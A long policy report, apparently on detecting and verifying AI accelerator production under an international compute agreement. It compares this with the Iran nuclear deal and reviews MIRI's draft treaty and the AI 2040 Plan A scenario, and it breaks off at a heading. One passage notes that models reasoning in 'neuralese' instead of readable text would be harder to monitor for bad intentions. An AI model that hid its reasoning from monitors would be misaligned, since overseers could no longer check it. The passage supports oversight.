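| 25 October 2026 | $390 billion | $29.2 billion | 13.4 |

In 2023 the commitments grew only as fast as the business. Nvidia seems to have met the first wave of demand partly by using its inventory faster, since the amount it held fell from 165 days of sales to 97. It may also have had spare wafers because its gaming revenue had fallen by 38 percent in a year. Higher prices explain some of the jump in revenue, so the number of accelerators rose by less.

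The only earlier sign in Nvidia's accounts was its revenue forecast. In late May 2023, with about two months of the quarter left, Nvidia predicted quarterly revenue of $11 billion, up from $7.2 billion the previous quarter, and Huang said the company was "significantly increasing our supply", according to AIwire's *NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for First Quarter Fiscal 2024* (2023).

The commitments had also been misleading the year before, when they rose without a surge in accelerator sales. OpenCapital, a financial data site, tracks a broader total that includes cloud contracts. That total rose 46 percent between late 2021 and spring 2022, to $11.4 billion. Nvidia's data centre revenue was $3.75 billion in the quarter to 1 May 2022 and $3.62 billion in the quarter to January 2023. Gaming sales collapsed, and Nvidia took a $1.34 billion charge, mainly for stock it no longer expected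 to sell. When the surge in accelerators did begin, in spring 2023, the total was lower than a year earlier.

OpenCapital's total was a better guide in the following year, when it nearly tripled as TSMC expanded packaging. But it rose only 15 percent between July 2024 and July 2025. Over roughly the same period, the number of accelerators sold grew by a similar 20 percent, while the total computing power sold nearly tripled. A government that watched only Nvidia's spending would have missed most of the growth in computing power.

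The commitments look more useful in 2026. They were $50.3 billion before the quarter that ended in January, according to Fortune (2026), and grew almost eightfold by October. Of the $279 billion reported in July, Nvidia expected to pay $87 billion in the financial year that starts in early 2027 and $88 billion in the year after. Outsiders could therefore see orders up to two and a half years ahead. But most of the July increase was for memory, whose price had risen steeply, so the increase doesn't show how many more accelerators Nvidia will make.

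Commitments can also fail to become sales for political reasons. In April 2025 the American government began requiring a licence to export the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia sold in China. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase obligations. This false alarm, unlike the one in 2022, involved real accelerators and parts, which a government could have seized.

### TSMC's spending and sales

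The first surge could not have been foreseen from TSMC's total spending. TSMC reported that its spending on plant and equipment fell from about $36 billion in 2022 to about $30 billion in 2023, and stayed near that level in 2024. Over the same two years, its CoWoS packaging capacity grew to more than twice its 2023 level and accelerator sales rose sharply. Packaging is cheap enough that TSMC can expand it quickly without much effect on total spending.

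Spending did rise sharply in 2026. According to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, TSMC first planned to spend $52–56 billion, then said in April that it would reach the top of that range. In July it raised the plan to $60–64 billion. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B* that 10 to 20 percent would go to packaging, testing, mask-making and related work. That is $6 billion to nearly $13 billion, so TSMC could double its packaging budget without leaving the published range.

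The plan also follows demand. TechSoda notes that TSMC has kept its spending at about 30 percent of revenue for three years. Morningstar, an investment research firm, attributes the July increase to cloud companies raising their 2027 budgets. If that is right, those budgets were an earlier sign of the expansion than the plan was.

TSMC publishes its revenue every month, but the total also depends on demand for phone and PC chips, and it fell in 2023 because that demand was weak. The split by product type is more informative. High-performance computing rose from 61 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 66 percent in the second, according to W.Media's *TSMC raises 2026 capital budget to US$ 64 billion* (2026). But TSMC reports this split only quarterly. By the time it published the second-quarter figures on 16 July, wafers sold in April could already have been in finished accelerators.

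Contract prices for ordinary memory chips (DRAM) began to rise steeply even later, in the last quarter of 2025, more than two years after accelerator sales took off. They also rise and fall with demand for phones and PCs, so treating a rise as a warning would cause many false alarms.

Trade statistics could give a little warning of an expansion. HBM made in Korea has to reach a packaging plant about eight weeks before the accelerators are finished, and Korea publishes partial export figures several times a month. A jump in memory exports to Taiwan might therefore come before a jump in accelerator output, but it might also mean that a buyer was stockpiling, as Chinese firms did in late 2024.

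### Buildings, machines and staff

The expansion was visible in construction much earlier than in company accounts. In December 2024, TrendForce relayed a press report that the steel frame of TSMC's packaging plant at Chiayi was taking shape. The same report estimated from floor area that AP8, the former display factory, could process 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. A 2026 forecast put AP8 at more than 40,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, so an outsider could have made a good estimate of its capacity two years ahead.

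The floor area didn't show what TSMC would make there. The December report forecast that TSMC would divide AP8's space among CoWoS and three other packaging technologies. TSMC later switched a line at Chiayi from one of those technologies to CoWoS, a change that would have been hard to see from outside.

The table compares each sign with the growth it could have predicted. This is growth in the site's own output for the packaging plants and Arizona, and growth in accelerator sales for the company accounts and prices.

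| Sign | First clear move | When output rose | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction at Chiayi | May 2024 | By June 2026 | Up to 25 months |
| Purchase of AP8 | August 2024 | End of 2025 to June 2026 | 16–22 months |
| TSMC sends technicians to Arizona | July 2023 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 15–17 months |
| First machines at AP8 | April 2025 (planned) | End of 2025 to June 2026 | 8–14 months |
| Nvidia's revenue forecast | Late May 2023 | May to July 2023 | Up to 2 months |
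| Nvidia's supply commitments | Published late August 2023 | May to July 2023 | None |
| TSMC's total spending | 2025 | From mid-2023 | None |
| Memory contract prices | Fourth quarter of 2025 | From mid-2023 | None |

The Arizona technicians are the best evidence on hiring. Their arrival showed that the plant was getting its tools, but not whether it would make phone chips, accelerators or, as it turned out, both.

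Orders for EUV machines can give the longest notice of an expansion. In October 2026, some of ASML's customers were asking about machines for 2029 and 2030, and a plant needs at least about seven more months to reach volume production after its first tools arrive. But these orders show little about packaging, which doesn't use EUV machines and was the tightest limit on accelerator production in 2023.

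Suppliers' expansion plans were visible in moderate detail. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts that should add capacity from 2027 through 2028. In November, Nvidia announced further expansion with Amkor and SPIL. These deals are more specific than a total in Nvidia's accounts because the suppliers and the stage of production are known.

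### Which signs to trust

An early sign of expansion is less useful if it is often wrong. Intel left Fab 42 without tools for years after finishing the building, so a satellite image of a new building may not show whether the plant will make chips in the next few years. Installed tools are stronger evidence because a company seldom leaves hundreds of expensive machines idle, although it may use them to make something other than AI chips.

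| Sign | Lead | Risk of a false alarm | If a state directed the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New logic plant | 2–5 years | High, since it may stay empty or make phone chips | Remains |
| New packaging plant | 16–25 months | Moderate, since it may package other chips | Remains |
| Delivery of packaging tools | 8–14 months | Low | Weakens, but foreign suppliers would know |
| Long-term supply contracts | None in 2023; up to 2½ years in 2026 | High | Disappears |
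| HBM shipments | About 2 months | Moderate, because of stockpiling | Remains if the memory crosses a border |
| Nvidia's revenue forecast | Up to 2 months | Low | Disappears |
| Total spending, revenue and memory prices | None in 2023 | High | Mostly disappears |

The delivery of packaging tools is probably the best single sign, because it gives several months' notice and is unlikely to be a false alarm. Tool orders would come even earlier. Delivery takes seven to nine months, so a plant like AP8 would have to order its first machines at least 15 months before it produced anything.

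### What a government could keep quiet

Most of the commercial signs exist because investors demand information. Huang told investors in August 2026 that Nvidia had secured enough supply for 70 percent revenue growth the following year (Fortune, 2026). A state programme would have no reason to make such a forecast. It could also stop companies from publishing accounts, pay for tools from a secret budget and set prices by decree.

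A government can't easily hide a leading-edge chip plant. Building one takes land, roads, power lines, a lot of water and thousands of construction workers. Foreign machines have to arrive by air or sea, and their makers would notice if a customer ordered many more. A state that had to build new plants would therefore give other states years of notice, even if it published nothing.

Switching an existing chip line to accelerators produces the fewest visible signs. The plant keeps the same buildings, tools and staff, and uses about the same amount of power. When Nvidia restarted H200 production in 2026, outsiders learned about it from company statements and people who talked to journalists. A government with HBM in stock could go from the first wafer to working servers in about 24 weeks.

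The phone companies that lost their wafers would notice when deliveries fell short. Wafers already in the plant would keep coming out for three or four months after the switch, so that might not happen until about two months before the first new servers were ready. The companies could notice sooner if the plant normally showed them the progress of their orders. A government with its own phone makers could take wafers from them first and tell them to keep quiet.

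Converting memory lines would be harder to hide, because a large conversion would affect buyers worldwide. Ordinary DRAM takes a little over four months to make, so its supply would start to shrink about that long after a conversion. That would be three or four months before the first accelerators reached servers.

### What inspectors could count

An agreement could fill the largest gap by letting inspectors see what the plants make. Nuclear inspectors do something similar. States declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check these accounts with measurements, surveillance and visits to confirm the layout of each plant, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes. For wafers, the basic account would be

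unexplained wafers = opening stock + wafers received − wafers shipped − wafers scrapped − closing stock

A 1 percent gap in inspectors' counts matters more at some plants than at others. Suppose a phone-chip plant processes 50,000 wafers a month and inspectors can't explain 1 percent of them. Over a year, the unexplained wafers would total 6,000, enough logic for about 36,000 accelerators at six per wafer. A cap of 5,000 Rubins a year would need only about 44,000 HBM stacks, and 1 percent of those would be enough for about 50 accelerators. If the agreement banned other uses of HBM, inspectors would learn far more from counting memory stacks than from counting phone wafers.

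Plant visits would help check these accounts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines, and could examine a sample of chips partway through production. Estimating output wouldn't detect a switch from phone chips to AI accelerators, because the floor area and machines would be the same. Examining the chips might, since an accelerator die is several times larger than a phone chip and an engineer could easily tell them apart.

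The INF treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles, allowed much less access. Inspectors at former missile plants could weigh and scan departing vehicles but could not go inside, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. That worked for missiles because they are large. A standard carrier of 25 wafers is small enough for one person to lift and holds the logic for about 150 accelerators, so inspectors at the gate would miss too much.

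An agreement wouldn't need the same access everywhere. Wasil and colleagues point out that chemical weapons inspectors monitor plants more intensively if they make more dangerous chemicals. Under a chip agreement, inspectors could stay permanently at HBM and CoWoS plants, visit logic plants often, and reserve short-notice inspections for suspicious sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that interviews and whistleblower protections are likely to work, including for claims about chip production. Staff would know if a plant changed products, even if its records didn't show it.

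A register of chipmaking tools would be easiest to keep for EUV machines. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) gives their price as $150–400 million and notes that each has more than 100,000 parts. There are only a few hundred, and ASML's engineers visit them regularly. Inspectors would still have to be thorough, since one machine can process about 2,400 wafers a month at 3 nm if the rest of the plant can keep up. The older immersion machines that SMIC uses would be harder to track because they are more widely available, as would packaging tools, since a large plant may have 2,000 of them from many suppliers.

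Chain-of-custody records would track each accelerator from the wafer to the data centre. Outsiders can't fully trace this route today. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier accelerators to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China. Smaller known companies held some of the remaining 3.4 million, but hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, had no known owner. Serial numbers and tamper-evident seals could close this gap for new accelerators but wouldn't help find old ones.

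Plants closed under an agreement might not need inspectors there all the time. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests confirming closures with satellite images and electricity data. Arms-control treaties already protect some of this surveillance. Uppsala University (2026) found ten treaty clauses that forbid interference with another state's monitoring, but all are in treaties between two parties, so an agreement with many members would have to adapt them. The Uppsala study also favours a neutral inspectorate, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate and their findings would be easier to dismiss as political.

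Chipmakers would worry about their secrets. TSMC makes chips for competing firms, and its manufacturing recipes are among its most valuable property. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes neutral verification bodies and ways to share data while protecting confidential details. The paper mainly addresses tampering with chips rather than counting them, and it concludes that no single technique gives enough protection.

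Inspectors could also miss small quantities, and they would depend on intelligence agencies to find plants that a state hadn't declared. Scher and Thiergart still expect it to be easier to track chips through their narrow supply chain than to find secret data centres.

Inspections would help most where outside signs are weakest. Inspectors who saw each day's wafer starts could detect a switch to accelerators within days, more than five months before the first servers were ready. A government could avoid detection by expelling the inspectors first, but other states would take the expulsion as a warning.

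## The Iran nuclear deal's limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers limited both the centrifuges that enrich uranium and the amount of enriched uranium Iran could hold. These limits are similar to limits on chip plants and chip stocks, which no agreement has yet imposed together. The deal's main aim was to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which here means the time needed to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the time needed to build the bomb itself.

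### How enrichment works

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent and weapons need about 90 percent. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas, which pushes the heavier molecules outwards and leaves slightly more uranium-235 near the centre. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so Iran linked its centrifuges in cascades of 164 or 174, as Glaser, Mian and colleagues explain in *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program* (2014).

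Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The simplest estimate of breakout time is

years = SWU still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does about 0.7 to 1 separative work units (SWU) a year. Making enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU when starting from natural uranium, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Glaser and colleagues estimate that it takes only about 1,500 SWU when starting from uranium already enriched to 3.4 percent.

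Starting from low-enriched uranium (LEU) saves so much work because most of the unwanted atoms have already been removed. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Enriching to 3.5 percent means removing about 800 of the others. Going from there to 90 percent means removing only about 192 more.

### What each limit added

The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at its Natanz plant for ten years. It could keep another 1,044 at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, but not use them to enrich uranium. For 15 years it could hold no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium (LEU), measured as uranium hexafluoride and enriched to at most 3.67 percent. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) reports that Iran had over 18,000 IR-1s and 14 tonnes of LEU before the deal. American officials estimated that the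 limits would lengthen breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

The contribution of each limit can be worked out from Senate testimony by Albright (2014), in *Next Steps to Achieve a Comprehensive Deal*. He put breakout time at about two months with 18,000 IR-1s and plenty of LEU, and six months with the same machines and no LEU. It was also six months with 14,000 IR-1s and 500 kg, or with 10,000 and 1,000 kg. A simple formula fits the last three cases, where M is the LEU in kilograms and N is the number of IR-1s:

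months ≈ 0.5 + (99,000 − 44M) ÷ N

The 0.5 represents two weeks of setup. The formula works only up to about 1,000 kg of LEU. With more, Iran could make a bomb without using any natural uranium, and the second term would fall to about 25,000 ÷ N. For 10,000 centrifuges, this would cut breakout time from six months to three.

| Limits | IR-1s enriching | LEU | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18,000 | Plenty | 2 months |
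| Centrifuges only | 5,060 | Plenty | About 5 months |
| Stock only | 18,000 | 300 kg | About 5 months |
| Both | 5,060 | 300 kg | 16–18 months |
| Both, but Iran reinstalls stored IR-1s | 5,060, then rising | 300 kg | 12.4 months |
| Both, but Iran also reinstalls stored IR-2ms | 5,060, then rising | 300 kg | 7–8 months |

The last two rows are Albright and Burkhard's estimates, and the three above them are approximations from the formulas. Either limit alone would have added about three months. Together they added far more, because the centrifuge limit cut Iran's capacity by about 70 percent and the stock limit more than tripled the work remaining.

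Much of that gain depended on the centrifuges Iran had stored instead of destroying. The official estimate of a year was based on Iran reinstalling only IR-1s. Albright and Burkhard thought Iran would probably also reinstall about 1,000 IR-2ms, a more powerful model, and that this would take three months. Glaser and colleagues had estimated that installing 1,000 advanced centrifuges would take at least six months, though they assumed Iran would have to assemble them from parts.

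Analysts also disagreed about the IR-1's performance. A Washington Institute analysis estimated 1.3 SWU a year, based on a remark by Iran's nuclear chief, which would cut breakout time under the deal to seven or eight months. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* defends the figure of 1 SWU. It argues that Iran had little reason to hide what its machines could do because it wanted to build up LEU quickly.

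### Why the deal needed both limits

With a centrifuge limit alone, Iran would have had to go down to about 2,000 IR-1s to reach a one-year breakout time. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a critical article from an American think tank, says 4,000 to 6,500 were reportedly under discussion. A stock limit alone couldn't have reached a year, because 18,000 IR-1s needed only six months even with no LEU, and they would have made several hundred kilograms of LEU every month. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) describes how using both limits let the negotiators loosen one in exchange for tightening the other.

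Albright considered the centrifuge limit more important because a limit on uranium stocks is easy to reverse. Working centrifuges keep producing low-enriched uranium, so Iran had to keep exporting or diluting it to stay under the stock limit. With 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges, Iran could have gone 500 kg over a stock limit in two months while blaming technical problems or late shipments. To exceed the centrifuge limit, it would have had to install more machines, which is harder to pass off as an accident.

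The limit on uranium stocks mattered most for the first bomb. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, from the Wisconsin Project, estimated in 2020 that Iran's 6,104 working IR-1 centrifuges could make enough material for one bomb in 2.3 months but would need 3.5 years for five. Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for only one bomb, so it would have had to enrich natural uranium for the other four.

The one-year goal reflected how long other countries might need to respond. CFR, another American think tank, published an estimate that a decisive military response would take two weeks to several months, and effective economic pressure at least half a year. The Washington Institute's fact sheet suggests that if Iran hid its work, inspectors might need about three months to confirm a violation from environmental samples. A one-year breakout time would then leave about nine months of warning.

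### What Iran expanded after 2018

The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later. On 1 July 2019, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, reported that Iran's LEU stock had passed the limit. A week later it reported that Iran was enriching uranium to 4.5 percent. Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November, and in January 2020 it announced that it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuge numbers.

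| Date | Iran's stock and centrifuges | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 300 kg of LEU, 5,060 IR-1s enriching | 7–8 months if it reinstalled IR-2ms |
| February 2020 | About 1,500 kg of LEU, 6,104 IR-1s enriching | 3.8 months |
| September 2020 | LEU more than ten times the limit, advanced centrifuges just arriving | 3.5 months |
| September 2021 | More advanced centrifuges and more highly enriched uranium | About 1 month |
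| Mid-2022 | 43 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent | Zero |

The September 2020 estimate comes from Israel Defense's *Iran is 3.5 months away from producing fissile material for nuclear bomb* (2020), and the 2021 estimate comes from The Jerusalem Post's *Iran could have a nuclear weapon in 1 month*. The table starts from 7–8 months instead of the official one year because the February 2020 estimate also assumes that Iran would reinstall its IR-2m centrifuges.

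Breakout time roughly halved in the first eight months of violations, mostly because the uranium stock grew and became more enriched. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium rose by only about a fifth. JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019), from a group that opposed the deal, had predicted that a growing stock would shorten breakout time steadily rather than suddenly, and that higher enrichment would speed up the decline. Enriching to 4.5 percent instead of 3.5 percent cut the low-enriched uranium needed for a bomb from 1,250 to 900 kg.

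Centrifuges became more important from 2021. Iran had about 1,300 advanced centrifuges installed or being installed in February 2021 and about 14,600 in May 2025, according to Iran Watch, which tracks Iran's weapons programmes. *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) estimates that Iran's working enrichment capacity rose by about a third in one quarter of 2022, from 12,600 to 16,600 separative work units (SWU) a year.

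The estimate of zero comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent was slightly above the IAEA's threshold for a possible bomb, and a crude weapon can use uranium at that level. Iran would still have had to enrich the uranium further for a weapon that needed 90 percent.

By 2025, restoring the limit on uranium stocks alone would have achieved little. At Iran Watch's assumed outputs, the advanced centrifuges installed that May had a capacity of about 67,000 SWU a year. By the simple formula, they could have made enough material for one bomb from natural uranium in about four weeks, though real plants are less efficient.

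### The strikes and the missing uranium

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war in June 2025 and destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants. Another war, which began on 28 February 2026, did further damage to nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. As of 13 November 2026, Iran hadn't let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025.

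The IAEA's last estimate, from 13 June 2025, put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kg. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can't establish how much Iran has now or where it is. Inspectors have also never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the strikes began. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

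The missing stock matters because a small plant could use it quickly. Iran Watch estimates how long a secret site with 3,132 advanced centrifuges would need to make enough material for five bombs, not counting the time to build the site:

| Starting material | Time for five bombs |
|---|---|
| 60 percent uranium | 15 days |
| 5 percent uranium | 153 days |
| Natural uranium | 496 days |

Iran may be able to salvage some of the nearly 4,000 advanced centrifuges that were installed but not running when the strikes began. US intelligence still puts breakout time at nine to twelve months, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran’s Nuclear Breakout Time Remains Unchanged*. That estimate includes the time to build a usable bomb, so it isn't comparable with the earlier estimates.

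### How chips differ from uranium

Chip plants are like centrifuges in that both determine how fast a state can add to its stock. A state with too few accelerators must make the rest at whatever rate its plants allow. But accelerators are a finished product, so they are closer to weapon-grade uranium than to low-enriched uranium. A state that already had enough of them could break out without making more, however tightly an agreement had limited its plants. Stockpiled high-bandwidth memory is more like low-enriched uranium, because it shortens production but is useless by itself.

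A bomb uses up its uranium, so five bombs need about five times as much as one, whereas the same accelerators can be used for one training run after another. A state with half the accelerators it wanted could also reach a given total amount of computing by running them for twice as long, but half a bomb's worth of uranium isn't enough for a bomb. Uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years, so Iran's stock could shrink only if Iran exported, diluted or used it. Accelerators, however, break down and fall behind newer designs, so existing stocks would gradually lose value under a production cap.

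Centrifuges are much easier to hide than leading-edge chip plants. Iran built Fordow in secret to hold about 3,000 centrifuges. That many centrifuges need only about 3,000 square metres, while TSMC's AP8 packaging plant is over 30 times as large. Iran can also make its own centrifuges, but a leading-edge chip plant needs EUV machines from ASML. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), older nuclear inspections focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding a secret leading-edge plant, though hidden AI chips could be as hard to find as hidden uranium.

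Chip plants also respond more slowly. Albright allowed two weeks to set up working centrifuges for a breakout, whereas a chip plant switching to accelerators would need at least 24 weeks before its chips were in working servers. A production cap could therefore delay chips longer than uranium, provided existing stocks were small.

But limiting chip plants would do much more economic harm than limiting Iran's centrifuges did. Russia already supplied fuel for Iran's only power reactor, so Iran could give up most of its centrifuges without losing any electricity. Cutting leading-edge chip capacity by a similar share, 70 percent, would cause severe shortages of phones and computers.

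## Three proposals for chip production under an agreement

Published plans for a compute agreement differ widely on how much of this damage to accept. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would keep accelerator plants open under inspection and allow a yearly limit on their output. The AI Futures Project proposes letting computing power grow about 10,000-fold in ten years, but putting the hardware where a rival could destroy it. The AI researcher David Krueger proposes getting rid of the plants.

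### What MIRI's draft would allow

Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Their draft would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to keep any group of accelerators larger than 16 H100-equivalents at a monitored site. Article VI covers chip production.

Inspectors would follow logic dies and HBM from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly, then track each accelerator until its owner installed it in a declared data centre. A plant whose output they couldn't track would have to stop making accelerators until the agreement's technical body approved its monitoring. Few plants would have such monitoring on the first day, so under a strict reading much of the world's production would stop for a while. Article VI sets no deadline for setting up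 the monitoring, though owners of existing accelerators would have 120 days to declare them.

The draft's broad definition of AI chips may include hardware that was designed for other purposes but works well for AI, so it could cover the gaming graphics chips that a cap on accelerators with HBM would miss.

The rules for trade are stricter for equipment than for chips. "Advanced" here means 28 nm or better.

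| Product | Sales within and between member states | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Normally approved, and tracked | Normally refused |
| Equipment for making accelerators | Only if the Executive Council agrees unanimously | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Only with authorization and tracking |

Scher and colleagues justify the difference by how long each product stays useful, which is a few years for an accelerator and much longer for a plant. For example, the two plants TSMC first planned in Arizona could supply logic for about 3.6 million accelerators a year. After a decade, a country that bought 3.6 million finished accelerators would have little useful hardware left, while a country that bought the plants could have made logic for 36 million. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the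 United States and China, would therefore have to consider whether a buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement.

The last row of the table could undermine this rule, because phone chips and accelerators need mostly the same tools. The draft leaves a full list of accelerator-making equipment to an annex that nobody has written. If the annex left out lithography machines ordered for phone-chip plants, a member could buy as many as ASML would sell it. If the annex included them, Washington and Beijing could each veto any member's new phone-chip plant.

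Article VI also lets inspectors leave once a plant has properly closed or changed its product. A logic plant that moved from accelerators to phone chips might then go unmonitored, even though it could switch back and have new accelerators in servers within about 24 weeks. The technical body could prevent this under another clause, which covers plants "potentially producing" AI chips.

### A yearly limit with no number

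Under paragraph 7 of Article VI, the Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips" to prevent a rapid breakout. The limits should leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses.

The paragraph gives no number for the limit and doesn't require the council to set one. Because the council needs consensus, either the United States or China could block a limit, and a government considering leaving the agreement would have a good reason to block it. The limit's stated purpose is to prevent excess capacity, but it would apply to the number of chips made, so a state could obey it while owning plants that could make many times its quota.

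The strictest limit that fits the paragraph would allow only replacements. On average,

yearly production = stock of accelerators ÷ years each one lasts

The world's accelerators might total 56 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, if sales that year grew as estimated earlier. If each chip lasted five years, a limit that allowed only replacements would average about 11 million H100-equivalents a year, or a third of estimated 2026 sales. Those 11 million equal about 4.5 million B200s, close to the number of Blackwells that Nvidia shipped in 2025.

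Actual replacements would be spread far less evenly over time, because most accelerators are new. The table assumes that the agreement starts in 2027 and that every accelerator lasts exactly five years.

| Year of sale | H100-equivalents sold | Year of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 million | 2027 |
| 2023 | 1.3 million | 2028 |
| 2024 | 5.3 million | 2029 |
| 2025 | 14 million | 2030 |
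| 2026 | 35 million (extrapolated) | 2031 |

Plants would have almost nothing to make for two years, then would need their full 2026 capacity again in 2031. Governments would have to keep the plants and their staff ready in the meantime, which would also keep them ready for a breakout. The council could instead allow a steady 11 million accelerators a year, but the world's stock would then grow by almost half by the end of 2029, before falling back as those sold in 2025 and 2026 wore out.

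A limit would also need to count computing power rather than chips, because an owner could otherwise replace each H100 with a B200 and get 2.5 times the computing power. Another article of the draft agreement restricts research on faster accelerators and better ways of making them, so this kind of growth would mostly end once owners had moved to the best existing design.

Scher and colleagues propose a complete ban on new accelerators as a fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. Inspectors would still have to confirm that plants were closed or making other chips. They also consider destroying existing accelerators, which would lengthen breakout time because a state would first have to learn to make chips, a slow process that is hard to hide. But they think inspectors can track accelerators and check how owners use them, so they aren't convinced that the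 longer breakout time would justify losing the benefits of AI.

### Why Plan A lets computing power grow

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that it presents as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They pause progress in AI software around 2030 and later allow it to continue slowly, so most improvement in AI comes from using more computing power.

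Plan A allows so many more accelerators partly because governments can count and guard them, while anyone can copy an algorithm. The plan makes AI research public so that companies gain less from racing and outsiders can check for dangers, so any improvement in software would also reach covert projects.

Extra computing power would also let developers choose safer methods that are less efficient. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written words, which people can read and check for signs of bad intentions. A model that reasoned in strings of numbers, sometimes called neuralese, might be more efficient but much harder to monitor. With plenty of accelerators, governments could ban neuralese and still get capable models, which they could use to speed up safety research.

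*Introducing Plan A*, a post on the writer Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes joint American and Chinese control over the supply of new chips, all of which would go to audited data centres. The post calls this control easy to establish because so few companies can design AI chips. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, adds that governments would auction permits for new computing power and robots, then use the money to pay citizens a dividend. Plan A therefore includes a kind of production cap, but one that rises quickly.

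Plan A treats consumer devices as less of a concern. It estimates that training one frontier model on phones and personal computers would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's supply, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The post adds that not even China could secretly enlist that many. But the estimate covers only finished devices, not plants that could switch from making phone chips to making accelerators.

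It is also unclear how governments would agree on the number of permits. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario has no actual decision procedures, although the scenario describes the monitoring and the military stalemate in detail. MIRI's draft at least specifies that nothing changes when there is a disagreement.

### Data centres within a rival's reach

Plan A's main safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. In Plan A, governments would prepare for the destruction in advance.

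Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from an AI research group, describes how Plan A would work. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If either government broke the agreement, the other would stop sending messages and destroy the violator's data centres. Each side's chip plants and robots would be in special zones that the other could also destroy.

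Plan A puts the data centres in these locations so that neither side could easily defend its own. American staff in Mongolia couldn't hold off the Chinese army, but they could wreck the equipment before they left, so China would gain nothing by seizing the site. Plan A warns that if the data centres were further from the rival, the two sides might fight over them, or one might decide that attacking wasn't worth the effort.

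Each country would also keep some accelerators in "cold storage", safe from attack, so that it would still have some if the agreement collapsed. Each country's share would match its share before the agreement.

| Country or group | Share of computing power in 2040 | Share of cold storage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
| China | 20% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 45% | 12% |

These reserves would protect the United States' lead and give China a reason not to carry out its threat. The United States would have less than twice as much computing power as China before the destruction, but ten times as much afterwards.

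Chip plants are more difficult to fit into this arrangement than data centres, because many of the most important ones are in neither country. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others have their own interests and would bargain for exemptions, technology and security guarantees. Taiwan, for example, would have to accept that its largest company's plants were targets. Those plants are already within range of Chinese missiles, so the harder task might be giving the United States an equally credible threat against plants in China.

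### Forethought's objection

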